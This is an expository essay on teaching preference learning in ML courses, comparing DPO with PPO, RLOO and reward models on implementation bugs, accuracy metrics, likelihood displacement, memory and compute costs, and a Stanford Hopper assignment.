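Reinforcement learning adds most of the work. In *Lecture 4* of his course, Lambert goes through the code for PPO. The policy generates responses, and the program stores six things about them: the tokens, a mask showing which tokens belong to the response, the tokens' log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model, the value network's predictions, and the rewards. The student then combines the KL penalties and the reward model's score into one reward per token.

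The next component turns these rewards into an advantage for each token. The usual method is generalized advantage estimation, which works backward from the end of the response:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, $V_t$ is the value network's prediction at that point, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$, typically 0.95, controls how strongly prediction errors affect the advantages of earlier tokens. Without the KL penalty or the discount, a three-token response with a final reward of 1 and predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 has advantages of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.6, so PPO makes all three tokens more probable.

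Programs pad short responses so that all rows in a batch have the same length. One of the silent bugs on Lambert's list is to put the score at the end of the padded row instead of at the last generated token. The program doesn't crash, because the arrays still have the right shape, but the response above then seems to end with no reward. Its advantages become -0.45, -0.58 and -0.4, and PPO makes every token of a good answer less probable.

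The student then writes PPO's clipped policy loss and the loss for the value network. The value loss is usually clipped too, and the student must stop gradients from flowing through its targets. Lambert's table of typical PPO settings has seven rows, while the supplement recommends values for three. *Multi-Stage RLHF from Scratch* (2026), a personal project that implements SFT, a reward model, PPO, GRPO and DPO on the same architecture, gives a similar account of what DPO removes.

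A student can also build the second stage with RLOO instead of PPO. Lambert's code for the RLOO advantage takes only a few lines because the algorithm has no value network.

| Component the student writes | DPO | Reward model + RLOO | Reward model + PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen reference model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss on preference pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
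| Scoring head | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generation during training | No | Yes, several responses per prompt | Yes |
| KL penalty as a separate term | No | Yes | Yes, token by token |
| Advantages | No | Score minus the others' average | Generalized advantage estimation |
| Value network and its loss | No | No | Yes |
| Probability ratios and clipping | No | No | Yes |

DPO has fewer components than either PPO or RLOO, but an instructor who compares it only with PPO overstates how much simpler it is. Three rows of the table show differences between RLOO and PPO that have nothing to do with learning from preferences.

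### Why the loss is easier to grade than a training run

The DPO loss is a single number when the weights and text are fixed. An instructor can run a correct solution once on two tiny models, store the answer, and check every submission against it in seconds. The supplement includes a test for the DPO loss function. *Capstone Lesson 40*, an online lesson on writing DPO from scratch, adds a test of the gradient's direction, which would catch a sign error.

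Training runs are harder to check. Two correct programs can produce different curves because they shuffle the data differently, and an incorrect one can produce a convincing curve. For the full run, Stanford's staff ask for a script, a screenshot of the validation curve and short written answers, all of which someone has to read. Automatic checks of a run tend to be weak. One test in *test dpo trainer*, a test file from Hugging Face's TRL library, trains a tiny model at a learning rate of 0.9, 900,000 times what Stanford recommends, then checks that the program recorded a loss and that the weights changed. This shows the library's developers that the code runs, but a student who had swapped the chosen and rejected responses would still pass.

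Passing the unit tests doesn't require the full run either. *Stanford-CS336*, bhaochen's public repository of solutions from working through the course alone, shows all the tests for Assignment 5 passing. Still, bhaochen reports skipping a few parts of the course for lack of a large enough GPU.

Most functions in a reinforcement learning exercise are as easy to test as the DPO loss. For four responses with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, a correct RLOO function must return advantages of 2/3, -2/3, -2/3 and 2/3. But a test of the DPO loss covers nearly all the mathematics specific to DPO, while many PPO bugs come from how functions are connected, which tests of single functions miss. For example, the code that computes advantages may be correct but receive a reward in the wrong position.

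### Errors that DPO still permits

Students without a unit test often rely on checking that the first loss is 0.693. But every log-ratio starts at zero no matter which tokens the program scores or how it combines them. A student can use the wrong template, average log-probabilities instead of summing them, or swap the chosen and rejected responses, and still see 0.693. After a swap, the loss falls smoothly as the model learns to prefer the worse answers, and the student finds out only by reading the model's output.

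It is easy to average the token log-probabilities by mistake instead of summing them, since the usual SFT loss is an average over tokens. Suppose the chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-ratio of +2, and the rejected one has 60 tokens and a log-ratio of -3. With sums and a beta of 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. With averages, the log-ratios shrink to 0.1 and -0.05, and the loss is 0.686, close to its starting value of 0.693. Averaging can also reverse the order of a pair. Log-ratios of -4 and -6 rank the chosen response higher, but dividing them by 20 and 60 tokens gives -0.2 and -0.1, which ranks it lower. Some later methods normalize by length on purpose, but they use different losses and need different settings.

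Scoring the prompt's tokens along with the response is a bug in PPO, and Lambert lists it. In DPO it is harmless as long as the program sums the tokens' log-probabilities. Both responses follow the same prompt, so subtracting one total from the other cancels the prompt's log-probability. Stanford's staff recommend this shortcut to simplify the code. It fails if the program averages instead, because the program then divides the prompt's contribution by two different lengths. SFT has no second response to cancel the prompt, so a student who copies the shortcut into SFT code would train the model to write prompts as well as answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives a chapter to a masking bug that "silently kills" SFT.

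A wrong template causes problems after training, because students who train on one format and evaluate on another have adjusted probabilities for text that won't appear in use. The supplement's instruction to reuse the SFT template reduces this risk.

Mistakes with the reference model are easier to see. If the student loads the original pretrained model instead of the SFT copy, the first loss will usually differ from 0.693. If the program uses the policy itself as the reference instead of a frozen copy, the loss stays at 0.693 throughout training. In that case, if gradients flow only through the policy's side, the model still changes, but the weighting on each pair, which should shrink as the policy learns that pair, stays constant. Rafailov and colleagues' unweighted baseline, which ended up repeating "when", had the same defect.

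Some programmers leave out the reference model. *dpo_loss*, a page of documentation for a small software project, cites the 2023 paper but defines a function that takes only the policy's two log-probabilities. If these are -52 and -57, the first loss is 0.474, lowered by a preference that the policy had before training. Leaving out the reference model also removes the penalty for moving away from it.

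Reinforcement learning code also has hidden errors, some of which experts miss. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a bug in TRL's GRPO trainer, in which one setting corrected the KL term once for a whole response instead of separately for each token. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the bug only by comparing the code with another source. The possible errors in a DPO loss are at least few enough for an instructor to list and test. Fewer components therefore do leave fewer places for error, but students still need to read the model's outputs as well as its curves to catch errors in the data and the template, which lie outside the loss.

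### Two measures called accuracy

The supplement contains a mistake of this kind. It has students track the "classification accuracy" of the implicit reward on the validation pairs, counting a pair as correct when the chosen response has the higher log-probability. But the implicit reward is a log-ratio to the reference model, which this test leaves out. *Reward Auditor* (2025) makes the same substitution only when no reference model is available, whereas the supplement's setup already has one loaded on the second GPU.

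Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of -120 and the rejected one -80. After some training, the policy gives them -115 and -85. The log-ratios are +5 and -5, so with a beta of 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.5 and -0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. DPO has ranked the pair correctly, but the supplement's measure counts it as wrong because it compares -115 with -85.

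The pair may well stay in the wrong order by that measure. Reversing the raw order means closing a gap of 40, which takes a margin above 4 and a loss below 0.018. Even the optimal policy can keep a wrong order from the reference model. At this beta, it reverses a gap of 40 only if more than 98% of labelers prefer the chosen response. Length alone can produce a gap that large, so the gap needn't mean that the model is bad at ranking responses by quality. If each token contributes -2 to the log-probability, a 60-token response has a total of -120 and a 40-token response has -80.

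Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, showed how large the difference between the two measures can be. They called the comparison of raw probabilities "ranking accuracy" and found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42% on one dataset, worse than guessing, and 54% after they divided by length. They also trained three models on Anthropic's dialogues. When validation loss was lowest, Pythia 2.8B correctly ranked fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

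These models are now old, but the algebra behind the result doesn't depend on the model. Later work has changed the interpretation. Chen and colleagues treated the low scores as a flaw in DPO's objective. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the natural measure for the DPO loss is how often training shifts the balance toward the preferred response, relative to the reference model. They prove that as the loss approaches the lowest value any predictor could reach, this accuracy approaches its best value. The guarantee is loose, because with a loss 0.02 above that minimum, accuracy can still be up to 20 percentage points below its best value. But it applies to the measure that DPO trains, and no such guarantee exists for raw ranking.

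Students can still learn something from raw ranking. Chen and colleagues prefer it because the model generates text from its own probabilities, not from ratios to another model. Neither measure shows that the generated text has improved, and Wills and colleagues say so about theirs. The supplement's use of raw ranking to choose which model to save is harder to defend. When Chen and colleagues followed Pythia 2.8B through DPO training, ranking accuracy and the judged quality of its answers both rose at first, but later the accuracy kept rising while the quality fell. With 200 validation pairs, chance alone also moves an accuracy near 50% by about 3.5 points either way.

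Students can make the correction in one line by counting the validation losses below 0.693, since a pair's loss is below that value exactly when its implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. The starting point then needs explaining, because every pair is a tie before training. Code that counts only strict wins gives 0%, while the definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives 50% because it counts each tie as half a win. A student who plots both measures would learn more about the reference model than from the supplement's single curve.

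### What a student builds with a library

All of this assumes that students write the loss, but many don't. *dpo trainer*, the TRL documentation's page on its DPO class, shows how to start training with a few lines of Python that name a model and a dataset. The trainer applies the chat template, keeps the reference model, computes the log-probabilities and plots the results. According to Hugging Face's list of metrics, the accuracy the trainer reports is adjusted for the reference model, so students who use the library avoid the supplement's mistake but don't get the chance to discover it.

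In *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone using the library reports that the reward for chosen responses has risen to 15 and the reward for rejected ones has fallen to -35, and asks what the numbers mean. Anyone who had written the loss could work out the answer. If beta is 0.1, the log-probability of a typical chosen response has gone up by 150 and that of a rejected one has gone down by 350. At a margin of 50 the loss is practically zero, so those pairs now contribute almost nothing to training. The user had DPO working but couldn't tell that the run had probably gone too far.

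A student who uses the trainer only builds a dataset and chooses some settings. That can be worthwhile, and the best question in the Taiwanese homework on cilantro involves changing only the data. But using the trainer weakens the case for DPO as the simpler exercise, because TRL's reward-model trainer needs the same preference pairs and about as little code. The library already supplies most of the components that made the two-stage pipeline look too complicated to assign.

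## The case for stability and low cost

Instructors who call DPO stable could mean that the loss falls smoothly, that runs with different seeds and settings give similar results, or that the trained model behaves better than the one it started from. DPO has produced smooth losses much more reliably than it has improved behavior.

The DPO loss tends to fall smoothly because the preference pairs and the reference model's log-probabilities stay fixed throughout training. In PPO, every batch of responses comes from a slightly different policy, and the value network has to predict returns that shift as the policy changes, so even correct code can produce a jagged curve. But a lower DPO loss only shows that the gap between the two log-ratios has widened on the training pairs.

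### How the chosen response becomes less likely

In the earlier worked example, the reference model gives log-probabilities of -52 to the chosen response and -57 to the rejected one. If training lowers these to -56 and -70, the log-ratios are -4 and -13, so with a beta of 0.1 the margin is 0.9 and the loss is 0.341. This loss is lower than the 0.474 in the earlier example, even though the chosen response has become about 55 times less probable here and became seven times as probable there.

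Real runs show the same pattern. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 pairs of Anthropic's dialogues. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability fell from -247.2 to -308.3 for the chosen responses and from -258.9 to -436.9 for the rejected ones. No course would train for a thousand epochs, but more than half of the drop for the chosen responses had occurred by epoch 100.

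The lost probability goes to other responses, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their smallest experiment, models responded to statements with one word of agreement or disagreement. They gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B one epoch of SFT on the preferred words, then trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. The preferred word's probability fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

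A language model computes each word's score by comparing one internal vector with a stored vector for that word, so training can't set the scores separately. This means that training a model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "No" less probable. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, and the stored ones are -4 for "Never", -3 for "No" and +3 for "Yes". DPO moves the internal state in the direction from "Never" to "No", which increases it. If it increases by 1, each word's score changes by its stored number, falling by 4 for "Never" and by 3 for "No", and rising by 3 for "Yes". The loss falls because the score for "No" has risen relative to the score for "Never", but the model now answers "Yes".

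Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They had two chat models each write two responses per unsafe prompt, and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO trained the models only to refuse, and the loss fell as expected, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%.

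This is strong evidence against treating a smooth loss as a sign of better behavior, though it comes from data in which most pairs contained two similar answers. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in general instruction tuning, where DPO has improved many models.

### Other explanations

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains why chosen responses become less probable late in training. It attributes this to a "squeezing effect", which comes from pushing down responses that are already improbable. Suppose that four tokens at some position have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and the last belongs to a rejected response. A gradient step of size 1 on the scores, aimed only at lowering the last token's probability, raises the first token to 79% and cuts the second from 25% to 18%. Every token except the most probable one loses probability, including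 good alternatives that appear in no preference pair.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews an explanation based on the KL divergence. For responses sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

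If SFT has taught the reference model to write responses like the chosen ones, the average log-probability of the chosen responses must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. But chosen responses can differ from the reference model's typical samples, and Razin and colleagues found datasets on which the probability of chosen responses rose. Some researchers therefore go too far when they conclude that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely.

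In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the objective. They show that the DPO loss is the same even if the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that weaker objective, the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, so such a response almost always exists.

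### Remedies

Pal and colleagues proposed an early remedy, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. With a penalty weight of 5, the margin in the example above falls from 0.9 to -1.1 and the loss rises from 0.341 to 1.387, so the run no longer looks successful. The drawback is that the penalty weight must also be tuned.

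A related method adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. Common software, including OpenRLHF, already offers this option, and OpenRLHF's documentation page *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* notes that it often improves stability. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusals.

Razin and colleagues raised refusals further by filtering the data. They scored each pair by how similar the model's internal vectors are for its two responses, and kept only the 5% with the lowest scores. On a public dataset, the same kind of score also predicted how much the probability of chosen responses would fall. Edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict this. The score takes only one forward pass over the data, so students could use it to find the troublesome pairs and read them.

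Pipano and colleagues change the loss instead. In their version, SquaredPO, the effective beta for a response rises as its probability falls. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the original model's. DPO's win rate was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, whereas SquaredPO's stayed near 51%. Since 50% is a tie, SquaredPO mostly avoided making the summaries worse rather than improving them. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch became even less probable in each of the next three. A student who logs the chosen rewards can see the problem early and stop training.

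That log is more useful than the loss curve. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and training length. One improved the model in three areas of customer service, one reduced the banking score to 0.01, and another caused the model to lose its ability to handle airline and retail requests. Checking that the average chosen reward stayed above zero was a better way to choose a checkpoint than using the margin or accuracy.

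### Sensitivity to settings, and what students reported

Those 16 runs also count against the claim that DPO gives similar results across settings. Recommended values of beta vary widely too. OpenRLHF gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range, while Pipano and colleagues call 0.01 a standard choice. For a pair's loss to fall to 0.127, the gap between its log-ratios must reach 4 units at a beta of 0.5, 20 at 0.1 and 200 at 0.01. A low beta therefore lets each pair move the policy much further before the pair's gradient becomes small.

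The learning rate then determines how quickly this happens. Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, written for the company's hosted training service, recommends starting with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-5. It also warns that the model will behave strangely if the pairs are too unlike what the model normally writes, and suggests doing a light round of SFT first or sampling the pairs from the model itself.

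Students have run into these difficulties in the Stanford CS224R project *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, where they train the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with DPO and then with RLOO. Two student teams wrote reports on it in 2025. The reports are coursework, so some of the failures may come from undetected bugs.

One team tried betas from 0.01 to 0.2, learning rates from 1e-7 to 1e-6, and up to 61,000 preference pairs. Its best DPO model had a win rate of 0.0975 on the course leaderboard, just below the target of 0.1. More data made the answers worse, with repetition and stray symbols from other languages. The students called training unstable because of gradient spikes, but elsewhere in their report they described a run as under control because its loss stayed flat near 0.69.

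When beta is small, the loss can stay nearly flat while the policy changes a lot. At a beta of 0.01, a log-ratio gap of 5 lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.668, even though the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of 148.

The students then had GPT-4.1 mini write 2,500 new pairs, and this time the loss fell steadily. The resulting model scored 0.025, about the same as the 0.0275 from an earlier run on 5,000 ordinary pairs. The students had capped preferred responses at 800 tokens and rejected ones at 400, so the model may have learned to tell them apart partly by length.

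The other team compared DPO with four alternatives and called its DPO validation curve very unstable. A second run with larger batches and shorter text had a smoother curve, and its win rate against the SFT model rose from 52.3% to 57.4%. But the limit on answer length had a larger effect on the leaderboard score. The first DPO model scored 0.1575 with a 512-token limit and 0.065 with a 1,024-token limit. A class has to set the same limit for every model before it compares DPO results.

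Reinforcement learning went no better for these students. The second team's RLOO model won only 35.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the students did not look into why. Experts have had mixed results too. In Interconnects' 2024 *RLHF roundup*, Lambert says his group gained an average of 1.2 points across its benchmarks by switching a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from DPO to PPO on the same data. The group had less success with other base models, and getting PPO to work took weeks. Changing the data had helped more than changing the algorithm did, adding 2.9 points under DPO when the group moved from Anthropic's dialogues to UltraFeedback, a less noisy dataset.

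Instructors can therefore reasonably call DPO easier to run than PPO, but the evidence does not support telling students that a falling loss means a DPO run has probably worked.

### Memory: two models against four

DPO's low cost is easier to check than its stability, because most of the cost argument is arithmetic. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB in the common bfloat16 format, which uses two bytes per parameter. DPO needs two copies, the policy and the reference model, which take up 32 GB. PPO needs four networks, or 64 GB if they are all the same size.

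At two bytes per number, a frozen network takes 16 GB for its weights. A network in training takes 64 GB, because it also needs a gradient for each parameter (another 16 GB) and the two running averages per parameter that the Adam optimizer keeps (another 32 GB). The totals below leave out the memory for processing text, and programs that store the averages more precisely need more.

| Method, with 8-billion-parameter networks | Trained | Frozen | Weights only | With gradients and Adam |
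|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| PPO | Policy, value | Reference, reward | 64 GB | 160 GB |
| RLOO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward | 48 GB | 96 GB |
| GRPO with a program as reward | Policy | Reference | 32 GB | 80 GB |

The arithmetic matches what Stanford's CS336 staff found with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On an 80 GB GPU, they could process only two 512-token sequences at a time during SFT. That leaves no room for a reference model, so they suggest a second GPU for DPO.

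DPO needs half as much memory as PPO, but 64 of the 80 GB it saves come from dropping the value network, and RLOO saves the same 64 GB. If a program computes the reward, an online method like RLOO needs no more memory for its networks than DPO does. DPO keeps a small advantage because its training responses never change. A student can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, save them and unload the model, which isn't possible with a method that samples new responses.

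### The time spent writing responses

DPO also saves time because the policy doesn't have to generate text during training. A model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the weights from memory for each one. An H100 can read about 3.35 TB per second, so reading 16 GB of weights takes about 5 milliseconds, and generating a 500-token response takes at least 2.4 seconds. Generating 64 such responses one after another would take about two and a half minutes. At 40% of its peak speed, the GPU would take about five seconds to update the policy on the same text and run the reference model over it.

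A student who writes a simple generation loop could therefore spend nearly the whole run waiting for text. But an inference server such as vLLM, which CS336 students may use, generates many responses at once and reads the weights only once for each round of tokens. Ideally, all 64 responses take little longer than one. Real runs are slower because responses differ in length and the updated weights must be loaded into the server after every step, but generation no longer has to take up most of the run.

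Simple online methods also waste some of the text they generate. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all receive the same score. *DCPO* (2025) finds that, on average across four models, only 44.6% of responses contributed to an update, or about one in every 2.2 generated. Scores from a learned reward model are rarely exactly equal, so this problem mainly affects exercises in which a program marks answers right or wrong.

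The two-stage pipeline also needs another run over the preference pairs to train its reward model. DPO avoids that run. It still needs responses that someone has written and labeled, but a course that downloads a public dataset doesn't pay for that work.

### What courses spend

Preference learning is often a small part of an exercise's cost. Stanford's staff budget 24 H100 hours for SFT alone in CS336's 2025 supplement. The 2026 course site lists rental prices of $4.99 to $7.49 an hour for a B200, a newer and faster GPU. At those prices, 24 hours would cost $120 to $180, though the B200 should need less time. Evaluation takes more memory than the DPO run, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama that judges the answers needs two GPUs with more than 80 GB each. A class that switched to PPO would still have to pay for SFT and evaluation.

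Smaller models need far less compute. The second CS224R team used a single 24 GB GPU, where SFT took 7 hours and 40 minutes and one pass of DPO over 67,000 pairs took 2 hours and 44 minutes. The cilantro runs in Taiwan finish in minutes on a free GPU. PPO can also fit into a course at small scale, as in Stanford's CS234, where runs take 90 minutes. The Toronto project's handout, *RL for LM Fine-tuning*, keeps PPO manageable by using a small model and small batches.

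### Which costs have fallen since 2023

In 2023, small models that could hold a useful conversation were hard to find, so a realistic exercise needed a model with several billion parameters. By the arithmetic above, a half-billion-parameter Qwen needs 5 GB for DPO and 10 GB for PPO, and both fit easily on the CS224R team's GPU. *Aligning Qwen2.5-0.5B LLM with RLHF* documents one person's complete pipeline at this scale, with SFT, a reward model and PPO.

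Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed to train larger models. The student freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, perhaps 40 million for an 8-billion-parameter model. Only the adapters, which take about 0.3 GB in total, then need gradients and optimizer averages. The frozen weights can also serve as the reference model when the adapters are off. PPO's networks can share one set of frozen weights in the same way, and *Efficient RLHF* proposed a similar idea in 2023. Either method then needs about 17 GB before it processes any text, so DPO's twofold memory advantage almost disappears.

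With hosted training, students don't need their own GPU. In Ohio State's CSE 5525, they train a model of about 1 billion parameters on Thinking Machines' Tinker service, with a $250 credit. Hosted runs can still be slow. In the sample output of the company's DPO guide, one step on 255 pairs takes 28 seconds, and at that pace the whole run would take nearly five hours.

DPO still requires fewer resources than PPO for full training of an 8-billion-parameter model, since PPO needs twice the memory, a separate reward-model run and time to generate responses. Compared with RLOO or GRPO on a small model, DPO saves at most one frozen network and the generation time. Those savings matter to students who share a few GPUs or pay for their own, but most courses can now run a short online exercise without them.

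## What students learn from training a reward model

Training a separate reward model requires an extra run, but it doesn't take much compute. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used roughly 100,000 preference pairs to train a reward model with 2 billion parameters in about 12 GPU-hours and one with 7 billion in 36. The run gives a student a network that scores any response to any prompt and can be studied separately from the policy.

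### What a student can do with a score

Most students would start by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma reward model trained by Lin and colleagues reached 82.5% on UltraFeedback, which was labeled by GPT-4, and 71.7% on Anthropic's dialogues, which were labeled by people. A good model could score as low as the second figure because human labelers disagree. If two labelers agree 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, even a perfect model can match only 73% to 84% of individual labels, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

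A student can also learn what the score depends on by scoring text that appears in no dataset. For example, the student can delete the sympathetic opening from the better answer to the user who is panicking about a presentation, leave the advice unchanged and score the answer again. The student can then add the same opening to the other answer and rescore that one. If the score changes by a similar amount both times, the model probably rewards the opening itself. The same test works for headings, apologies and length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates a version of this test. It uses counterfactual changes to test proposed explanations of a reward model's scores, then uses DPO to train the explainer to favor the explanations that pass.

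Rewording the prompt is another useful test. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four responses to each question in different styles, then wrote prompts that each made one of them the right choice. They phrased each prompt in three ways. The most accurate model with a scoring head ranked the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings only 58% of the time.

In best-of-n selection, the student samples n responses from a language model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy needs no further training, so the student can see within minutes which kinds of responses the reward model scores highly. Picking the best of several responses is harder than ranking pairs, because one bad response with a high score is enough to make the choice wrong. The model from the rewording test ranked 70% of pairs correctly but picked the right response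 out of four only 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Finally, a student can train two reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed or the starting network, and then look for prompts where the two rank responses differently, which requires no new labels. Models with the same held-out accuracy may still differ on unfamiliar responses, and the responses they rank differently are worth reading.

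### Why the scores have no fixed zero

Suppose a reward model gives two responses to one prompt scores of 1.2 and 0.2, and two responses to another prompt scores of 6 and 4. These scores don't show that the second prompt received better answers. Each preference pair compares responses to a single prompt, so adding 5 to both scores for the first prompt would leave the loss unchanged on every pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the rewards as identifiable only up to prompt-dependent shifts. Even an unlimited number of comparisons of this kind would not determine those shifts.

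A student therefore can't assume that a response is good because it scores above zero, or use raw scores to find the prompts that a model answers worst. The student can still compare the average scores of two policies if both answer the same prompts, because each prompt's unknown constant cancels.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 between the rewards of two responses corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring one. The size of the gap loses this meaning if the labels are perfectly consistent. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all the gaps lowers the loss further, so the labels no longer fix the scale of the rewards.

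### The hopping robot in Stanford's CS234

Students in CS234, Stanford's reinforcement learning course, train a reward model and a DPO policy for the same task, which is to make a simulated robot called Hopper hop forward. The simulator computes a true reward at every step, so students can check the learned reward against it.

In Stanford's *CS 234* (2025), the third assignment begins with PPO on the true reward. Students run three random seeds with and without early termination, a rule that ends an episode when the robot leaves its "healthy" states. They then watch videos of two trained policies and say which they prefer. The PPO runs serve as a control. If PPO later fails with a learned reward, students already know whether it works with the true one and how much results vary between seeds.

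Next, students watch five pairs of clips from a preference dataset and note whether they agree with the labels. The staff ask students whether they would trust a reward learned from this data. Five pairs are too few to tell, since a student who agrees with four of the five labels has an estimated agreement rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 99%. But watching the clips shows students how hard the labeler's job was. In Stanford's *CS 234* (2024), each clip had 25 time steps and lasted 0.2 seconds. The 2025 clips have 200 steps and last 8 seconds, so they cover eight times as much motion at a fifth of the speed.

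Students then write the reward model. Each label compares two whole clips, but the network scores single steps, so the model adds up the step scores for each clip and puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. After running PPO on the learned reward with three seeds, students plot the learned and true returns and say whether they correlate. If both rise, the reward model has captured something useful about the task. If only the learned return rises, the problem is in the reward model, and if neither rises, the problem is probably in PPO. A language exercise with human labels has no true return to plot, so students would have to collect new judgments to tell these cases apart.

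In 2024 the staff also asked whether the learned reward is identifiable. In 2025 they asked whether enough pairs sampled under the Bradley-Terry model would recover the original reward. The pairs would not recover it exactly, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, which leaves the preference probabilities unchanged.

For the robot, that constant can change which behavior earns more reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 per step, so staying up for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 and falling after 100 steps earns 100. A learned reward that is 2 lower at every step fits the clip labels equally well. But if the episode ends when the robot falls, staying up earns -1,000 and falling earns -100, so PPO would train the robot to fall over. A language model's response gets one score regardless of its length, so adding a constant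 to that score doesn't cause this problem.

In the last part on preferences, students pretrain a policy on the preferred action sequences and then apply DPO. Stanford gives this part 25 points and the reward-model part 27. The DPO loss treats a response as a single decision, which suits a chatbot better than a robot, because each movement a robot makes changes the situation it faces next. The staff work around this by having the policy predict a sequence of actions, carry out only the first and then predict again. The policy also outputs normal distributions over continuous movements instead of probabilities for tokens, and it doesn't start from a large pretrained model.

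Students compare the DPO policy's returns with those from PPO on the learned reward. This comparison is hard to interpret because PPO trains in the simulator, while DPO trains only on a small offline dataset. The staff warn that the SFT and DPO videos may not look great for this reason. A worse result for DPO could come from the lack of simulator training, the awkward fit to the task or the lack of a reward model, and the assignment has no run that separates these causes. The comparison between learned and true return is much easier to interpret, and it is the part that a DPO-only exercise would lose.

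### Getting a reward out of a DPO model

A defender of DPO can reply that students do get a reward model, since, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the implicit reward acts as one. Extracting it takes two lines, given the log-probabilities of a response's tokens under both models:

```python
def implicit_reward(policy_logps, ref_logps, beta=0.1):
    per_token = beta * (policy_logps - ref_logps)
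    return per_token.sum(), per_token
```

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) notes, so a student can print each token's share, whereas a scoring head gives only the total. If a four-token response has log-ratios of 0.2, 2.1, -0.4 and 0.1, and β is 0.1, its implicit reward is 0.2. The second token contributes 0.21, and the other three nearly cancel out.

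The implicit reward has a definite zero, but every response scores zero before training, however good or bad it is, so zero doesn't mark a neutral level of quality. The score also omits the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels in the derivation of DPO, so comparisons across prompts are no safer than with a separate reward model.

A student can run all the earlier tests on the implicit reward, including best-of-n, but scoring each response requires running two networks instead of one. Only experiments can show whether the implicit reward passes those tests as often as a separate reward model does.

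### How well the implicit reward generalizes

In an early systematic comparison, Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on one of three preference datasets, then tested each model on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On the held-out pairs, the explicit reward model, which has its own scoring head, was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, nearly a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

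The result had exceptions. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward did about a point better than the separately trained reward model on two of the other datasets. It also averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 56.3%, mostly because of a large lead in reasoning.

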